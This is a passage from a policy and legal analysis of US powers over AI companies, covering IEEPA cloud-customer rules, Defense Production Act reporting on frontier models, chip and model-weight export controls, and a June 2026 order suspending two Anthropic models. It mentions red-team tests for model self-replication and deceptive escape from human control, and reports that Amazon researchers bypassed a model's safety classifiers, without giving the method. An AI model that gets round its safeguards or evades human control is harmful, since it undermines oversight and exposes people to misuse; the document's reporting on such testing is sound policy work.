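The main AI use of IEEPA so far concerns companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon and Microsoft. A foreign developer who can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them over the internet. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. Biden's 2023 order added duties aimed at AI:

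- A provider would report to the Commerce Department when a foreign person used its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run.
- Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to supply the same information, and the American provider would have to cut off any that refused.
- Foreign resellers would also have to check their foreign customers' identities and keep records such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

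Until the department set its own criteria, a model would count if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of linked machines able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, that cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The legal basis was strong because the transactions involved foreign customers, the emergency concerned foreign hackers, and IEEPA expressly allows the president to require records and reports about the transactions it covers. The tariff ruling does not undermine that legal basis.

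The rule never got past the proposal stage. The Commerce Department asked for early comments in September 2021, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which took on this work in 2022. The bureau published a full proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. Companies told the bureau that honest developers would move to foreign cloud providers to avoid the identity checks, and some wanted it to drop the reporting duties, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, by the law firm Akin. Akin still expected a final rule. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists nothing after comments closed in its entry *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*.

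When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order on customer identification stayed in effect, so the government still had a basis for part of the rule.

The same emergency statute can be used very quickly. In April 2025 Trump used it to raise one tariff on China from 34% to 84% in less than a week, and to 125% the next day. The cloud rule was slow because the government chose to write a detailed regulation and ask for comments first. Declaring an emergency allows the executive to act quickly but doesn't ensure that it will.

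In November 2026 the bureau pursued a related aim through export controls. Its rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. The bureau released the text on November 15, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later, followed by a 60-day comment period, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

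### The Berman Amendment

Even in a valid emergency, the president cannot use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit trade in information and informational materials, directly or indirectly. Congress added this limit in 1988, in what is known as the Berman Amendment, to protect books, films and other expression from economic sanctions. In 1994 it broadened the protection to cover material in any format, sent by any medium.

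In 2020 Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the amendment exempts informational materials, which users share on the app. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

An AI chatbot produces text and images, so an IEEPA order cutting off a foreign chatbot would face much the same objection. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, are harder to classify. They are information in the everyday sense, and people can send them abroad as an ordinary computer file. But weights also tell a computer what to do, and people can't read them. Bullock and colleagues make that argument about free speech under the First Amendment, and a government lawyer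 could make it about IEEPA. Bullock and colleagues consider it unclear whether the IEEPA exceptions cover sending weights overseas.

The cloud rule would have been easier to defend because it was mostly about who was renting the machines. The amendment also doesn't cover exports that the government already controls under certain export-control provisions, so a president who wants to restrict model weights has a good reason to use those provisions instead of IEEPA.

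## Compulsory model reporting under the Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied emergency powers only to cloud companies and their foreign customers. To get information from American AI developers, it used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which applies domestically and doesn't require the president to declare an emergency.

### What the Act lets a president do

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could organise industry for the Korean War. The Act began with seven titles, or parts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), three remain:

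- Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets the president help companies expand production, through loans, grants and promises to buy.
- Title VII holds the definitions and a mix of other powers, including the power to demand information from businesses.

Presidents have used the Act for products as different as missiles and baby formula. In June 2026, Trump used it to speed up munitions production (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), which was close to its original purpose. Two months earlier, he had declared natural gas pipelines and storage essential to national defence so he could subsidise them under Title III.

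Section 705 lets the president require "any person" to provide whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government must keep most of this information confidential. A company that refuses faces a fine of at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a developer that can afford to train a frontier model.

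### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a broadly capable model that performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception (Federal Register, 2023). A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

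These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training that was under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

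During the interim period, companies only had to disclose tests they had already chosen to run, although the law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting. Section 4.2 set no standard that a model had to pass and gave officials no power to delay a release, so a company could launch a model the day after reporting alarming results.

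Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included companies that rented out machines and never trained a model.

### The thresholds

Biden left the technical details to the Commerce Department, which was to define them and then update them regularly. Until it did, the order used the same figures as for cloud companies and added a lower one for biological models:

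- **Models in general:** training that used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations on whole numbers or decimals.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data:** more than 10²³ operations.
- **Clusters:** machines in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The threshold for biological models was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A cluster that just met the reporting threshold for clusters could perform that many operations in about 17 minutes at its theoretical maximum speed.

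Biden's order defined a dual-use model by what it could do, but set the thresholds by how much computing went into it. Covington read the order as covering only models that met both tests, and thought the order might not affect most AI systems.

Counting operations makes it easier to apply a reporting duty to planned training, because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

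### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The order had called for information "on an ongoing basis" without setting a schedule. Under the proposal, companies would report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would then have to answer the bureau's follow-up questions.

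Officials would have had some warning of large training runs, because companies would have reported each quarter on their plans for the next six months. If a company decided on a run at least three months ahead, the run would have appeared in a report before it began.

The bureau kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted owners of slower clusters from reporting. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

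### Whether the Act covers AI safety

The bureau put the new duty in its existing regulations on industrial-base surveys, according to the official summary in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security September 11, 2024* (2024). These surveys are questionnaires it sends to manufacturers to find out what American industry can produce. The placement reflects the government's best legal argument, that it was conducting another survey, this time of AI companies.

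The Act's text supports that argument. Section 705 covers any person and gives the president considerable discretion. The Act defines "national defense" to include military production, homeland security, and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Biden tied the reporting duty to this definition by describing its aim as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure. If the armed forces and power companies depend on a few AI models, the government has an interest in knowing whether someone could steal those models or turn them against their users.

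A demand for information is also mild compared with the Act's other powers. The legal scholar Dan Farber, writing about energy in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), observed that the DPA seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". If a president can tell a factory whose orders to fill first, the president can presumably also ask what the factory makes.

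Critics object that the Act is about production. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, emphasises that Biden drew his authority from a "Cold War–era law". Section 705 gives the president discretion only over information that helps to administer the Act, whose purpose, critics say, is to make sure the country can get the goods it needs for its defence. Section 4.2 of Biden's order instead set up continuing safety oversight of a product that companies sell mostly to civilians.

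Ordinary surveys differ considerably from the AI duty. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes industrial-base assessments as a way to raise awareness of possible declines in domestic manufacturing. In November 2026, for instance, the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to learn which costs and delays were holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. The AI duty would have required a handful of developers to report every quarter, with no end date, on whether their products could help someone build a biological weapon.

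The objection applies to some parts of the duty more than others. The size and location of computing clusters are facts about industrial capacity, which surveys exist to collect. The security of model weights is a little further from that purpose, but a government that relies on a technology has reason to ask whether a rival could steal it. Red-team results fit that purpose least, because they concern the harm a product might do to the public rather than a shortage of AI. The government would have needed the reference to critical infrastructure to justify requiring them. A court could have upheld the requirement to report clusters and struck down the requirement to report red-team results.

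Congress's changes to the definition of national defence give both sides an argument. Congress added emergency preparedness and later the protection of critical infrastructure, so the Act is clearly no longer just about weapons. But the additions suggest that Congress legislates when it wants the Act to cover a new subject, and it has never added the safety of commercial technology. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" in *The Defense Production Act* (2026). His main concern is subsidies, but the same worry applies to demands for information.

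A company that challenged the duty would have put several questions to a court:

- Does information about AI safety help to administer the DPA, and how far should judges defer to the president's "discretion" on that point?
- Does protecting critical infrastructure include guarding against dangers that a civilian product creates?
- Can section 705 support a permanent reporting schedule, or only an occasional survey?
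- Does the major questions doctrine apply to the duty?

After *Loper Bright*, judges would have interpreted the statute without deferring to the government's reading, but the explicit grant of discretion in section 705 would still have helped the government. The major questions doctrine was less of a threat to a survey of this kind. The government's case was weakest on the link between red-team results and defence production.

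No court ruled on any of these questions. The rule never became final, the order lasted less than fifteen months, and companies had little reason to fight an expensive lawsuit over a reporting requirement. Another president could therefore try the same approach without knowing whether it is lawful.

### The 10²⁶ threshold in 2026

Some critics disliked the threshold from the start. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power to decide who must report.

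The evidence against the threshold is much stronger now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the initial one.

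If section 4.2 had still been in force with its original thresholds, Anthropic would not have had to report on the training, weights or red-team results of most of its new models. It would probably still have had to report on some, since Kaplan's statement, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN, does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of large clusters would also still have had to report them, but the government could learn very little from a cluster's location and computing power about whether a model trained there can help someone make a weapon.

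The threshold became outdated because developers learned to get more from the same amount of computing. Nesov guesses that techniques that became available in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations, right at the threshold, to match a model that previously took 3 × 10²⁶.

Gains in training efficiency compound. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a level of ability that first takes C operations will take C/gᵗ operations after t years. If g were 3, a value chosen only for illustration, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, far below the reporting threshold.

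The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold, since Biden had told it to keep the technical conditions up to date. Its only proposal, in September 2024, kept the number at 10²⁶, though the case for changing it was weaker then. Regular cuts would also have required more developers to report each year, including many far from the frontier.

Officials could instead use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that AI companies base voluntary limits partly on this measure. Loss reflects efficiency improvements that a count of operations doesn't capture. But as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A reporting rule based only on loss could therefore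 miss a model that became dangerous at that later stage.

### Compelling a company to supply a model

A company that has to file reports can still decide what to build and whom to sell it to, but Title I of the DPA can limit that choice.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the military's terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept restrictions.

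The legal conditions for using Title I are stricter than those for requesting information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

Those conditions suit steel or vaccines better than software. A developer can't run out of copies of its model, though the computing power needed to run it may be scarce. Anthropic was also willing to sell to the Pentagon, and they disagreed over how the military could use what it bought, not over who should be served first. Title I clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is much less clear that it lets the government rewrite a supplier's conditions of use.

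An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been even harder to defend. It would have required Anthropic to make a new product, which goes well beyond asking for priority in the supply of an existing one.

The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is in tension with the threat, because using Title I would have required the government to find Claude essential to national defence.

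### Expiry and renewal

Most of the DPA, including the power to demand information under section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950.

The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, after Congress missed the deadline to renew it. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, thought the loss of the power to put government orders first would have the most widespread effects on contractors. Congress revived the Act in November and extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress extended it again to September 30, 2026. If Biden's reporting duty had survived until the autumn of 2025, it would have lost its statutory basis for several weeks.

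It is unclear whether Congress renewed the Act again after September 2026. A stopgap funding package that month extended a cybersecurity law to December 11, as David DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), but it may not have extended the DPA. The administration was still directing DPA money to energy projects in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), and the survey on 3D printing followed in November. Both suggest that the Act remains in use, but they don't prove that its compulsory powers are in force, because officials can sometimes spend money they committed before a law expired, and companies can answer a survey voluntarily.

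A longer renewal was already before Congress. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, and would stop the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information. It would also create a subcommittee of officials to study AI and other emerging technologies, including how they affect activities essential to national defence. It would leave open whether the government can demand red-team results.

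The bill would restrict Title I more sharply, letting a president use it only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That would make a threat like the one against Anthropic harder to carry out, although a president could try to rely on one of the dozens of national emergencies already in force.

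## Export controls on chips and model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the government's fastest standing power for binding AI companies. The Commerce Department can use it at any time to change what American companies may sell abroad. IEEPA requires a declared emergency, and the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but ECRA has neither limitation.

### Why export rules can take effect at once

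The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorises the control list and licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau also publishes its policy for reviewing licence applications. Officers normally refuse applications subject to a "presumption of denial", but have no default answer for those subject to "case-by-case review". The bureau can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without amending the control list.

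The controls also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but Rozenshtein points out that a control on a model's weights could still prevent some of a developer's own researchers from doing their work.

The bureau can act quickly because section 1762(a) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4821(a)) exempts nearly everything the government does under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. The bureau doesn't have to publish a proposal, take comments or wait 30 days before a rule takes effect, and it doesn't need good cause to skip those steps. The argument that defeated the diesel-engine rule in *Mack Trucks* would therefore fail against a chip rule. A company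 can still raise constitutional objections or argue that officials plainly went beyond the statute, and it gets a hearing if the bureau tries to fine it. But it can't ask a court to throw out an export rule simply because the bureau reasoned badly.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 had the same exemption, but in its section on *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress also asked the government to propose export rules for comment "to the extent practicable". The 2018 section has no such passage. It requires the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees of a change in advance and explain it, but neither committee can block the change.

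### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to keep China from obtaining militarily useful computing without restricting most trade, an approach known as a "small yard and a high fence", according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*.

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, which the bureau later called total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and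 it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit.

The bureau closed that gap on October 17, 2023, by dropping the data-link test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence whatever its data-link speed. The rule added a second measure, TPP divided by the area of the chip, to cover smaller chips that buyers could combine. Some data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 2,400 faced lighter requirements. The rule also covered Chinese-owned companies operating outside China.

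Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of that of the H100, its leading chip at the time. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), applied worldwide. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it became effective on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. Eighteen partner countries could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained cut off. Most other countries were each capped at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although data-centre operators that met security conditions could exceed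 the cap.

The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting requirement, and exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

The rule was legally in effect, but exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, so the country caps never limited a sale. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

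The announcement did not repeal the rule. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, only on November 19, 2026. In the eighteen months between the announcement and the removal, Morrison Foerster notes, companies couldn't be sure whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. ECRA would have let the bureau settle this at any time.

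### Reversals on the H20 and H200

Policy on the chips Nvidia could sell to China changed even more often:

- **April 9, 2025:** The government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China. It published no rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use.
- **July 14, 2025:** Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.
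- **August 2025:** Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.
- **December 2025:** Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
- **January 15, 2026:** The bureau moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

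The bureau's January rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 licensing threshold. An exporter must certify that American customers won't face delays and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

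The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so it has a better chance of getting a licence if it puts the chips in China.

The payments are legally questionable. Trump called the 25% share a tariff, but the Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports, and ECRA bars the department from charging fees for licence applications.

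By July 14, 2026, six months after the rule took effect, the government had approved sales of H200s to China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026), but hardly any had gone there. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

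### Why remote use fell outside the controls

When a Chinese company rents an advanced chip in Singapore, it sends data to the chip over the internet and gets results back, while the chip stays in Singapore. The bureau advised in January 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau took a similar view of software on American servers, which it said foreigners could use without an export taking place, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

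Most people use AI models that run on the developer's servers, so a customer abroad who types a question never receives the weights. The government can argue that certain answers are controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds that arguable, but it is a reason to block those answers and doesn't easily justify cutting off every foreign user. The question took on practical importance in June 2026, when the department ordered Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two models.

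For chips, the November 2026 rule gets around the 2009 opinion by regulating shipments. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of their past business "contestable".

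The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although the bureau administers ECRA and has the licensing specialists.

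### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access under ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, where that use poses a serious risk to national security, according to a summary in BillTrack50's *Remote Access Security Act*.

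The bill would allow the department to license access to chips, wherever they are. The November rule depends on someone shipping or transferring chips abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a narrower proposal from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, which would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department.

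The bill's effect on AI models is less clear, because it extends controls to remote use of items that are already controlled, and the bureau has just taken model weights off the list. To restrict foreign use of a model on the basis of its weights, the department would first have to control the weights again. It might instead argue that querying a model is remote use of the controlled chips it runs on, but it would then have to show that such use is dangerous.

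Opponents of executive action can also use the bill to argue that ECRA does not already cover remote access, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to add it. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, who introduced a Senate version in December 2025, acknowledged that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access", according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). A company fighting an order about remote use could quote them in court.

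The Remote Access Security Act is not law. The Senate received the bill in January 2026 and referred it to the Banking Committee, and The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists Senate passage as pending. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), published on November 16, mentions only House passage. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

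### Whether quick updating works

Nvidia adapted to each limit faster than the government responded, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security could have acted against each new chip in a day. Nvidia had the A800 ready about a month after the first limit, and the bureau took eleven more months to restrict it. The H20 could be exported to China without a licence for about a year and a half after the 2023 rule.

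One defence of the chip limits is that any numerical limit leaves some products just below it, and that a chip redesigned to comply is weaker. This defence works well for the 2023 rule, which left Chinese customers with 15% of the H100's processing score, but poorly for the 2022 rule, because the A800 kept all of the A100's processing power.

Sudden rules also prevent stockpiling. If the bureau had proposed the 2022 limits and taken comments for two months, Chinese companies could have spent those months stockpiling A100s. But that reasoning applies only when the government tightens controls. The bureau could have taken comments on the H200 rule, which loosened them, without that risk, but ECRA exempts both kinds of change from the requirement to take comments.

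Issuing controls quickly does much less against smuggling, which is already illegal. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the government had not sent it an is-informed letter about Megaspeed or put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the public list of foreign parties that need special licences. Tang reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

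Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that, as far as he knows, Megaspeed diverted nothing. But a senior Democrat who attended his closed interview on December 1, 2026, said Huang now accepts that some Nvidia chips reached China. Two days later, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee listed "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

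The frequent changes make it hard to learn whether any of these policies work. Huang argues that restrictions could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei build a protected market, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues against selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Testing either argument would take several years of steady policy, because companies take that long to design chips and build factories, but the government promised to grant H20 licences 96 days after it began requiring them. Even if the rules stayed the same, stockpiles and smuggled chips would make the results hard to interpret.

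The rule on remote access is the best evidence for the defence. The bureau's rule took effect within days of its release, when the House bill had been before Congress for nineteen months. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". Throughout those years, the bureau had the power to issue a rule without waiting for comments.

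## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Until June 2026, the Commerce Department had mostly used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers. That month it sent one about two Anthropic models. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The letter arrived three days after the models' launch, and the department lifted the order 18 days later.

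### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

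US officials and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, were among those who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

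On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Officials then held several calls with Amodei, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

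The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination or release it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

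Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating them.

### Two accounts of the flaw

The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and from unnamed officials. Anthropic has published its own version, and a person familiar with the company gave Nolan further details.

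| | Administration officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A grave bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A narrow bypass that exposed a few minor software flaws |
| What it added to attackers' abilities | Access to a model more dangerous than any other on the market | Nothing that other public models couldn't already do |
| What happened before the order | Officials spent hours asking for help, and Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier word of a national security threat |
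| Why the government acted | As a reluctant last resort | Because of a misunderstanding |

Anthropic has the better evidence on what the bypass could do. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 from China's military would not have denied its forces that ability.

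Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so outsiders could check the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The government has published no comparable tests.

Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested its safeguards before and after the company strengthened them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

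The government may have had evidence that it couldn't disclose. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Hours of calls and a 90-minute deadline could both have happened. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Whether that charge is fair depends on how serious the flaw was, because a company can reasonably keep a model online while it investigates a minor flaw.

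### How the department lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction, according to people Bloomberg interviewed for a story in Fortune (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it blocks more harmless coding requests too.

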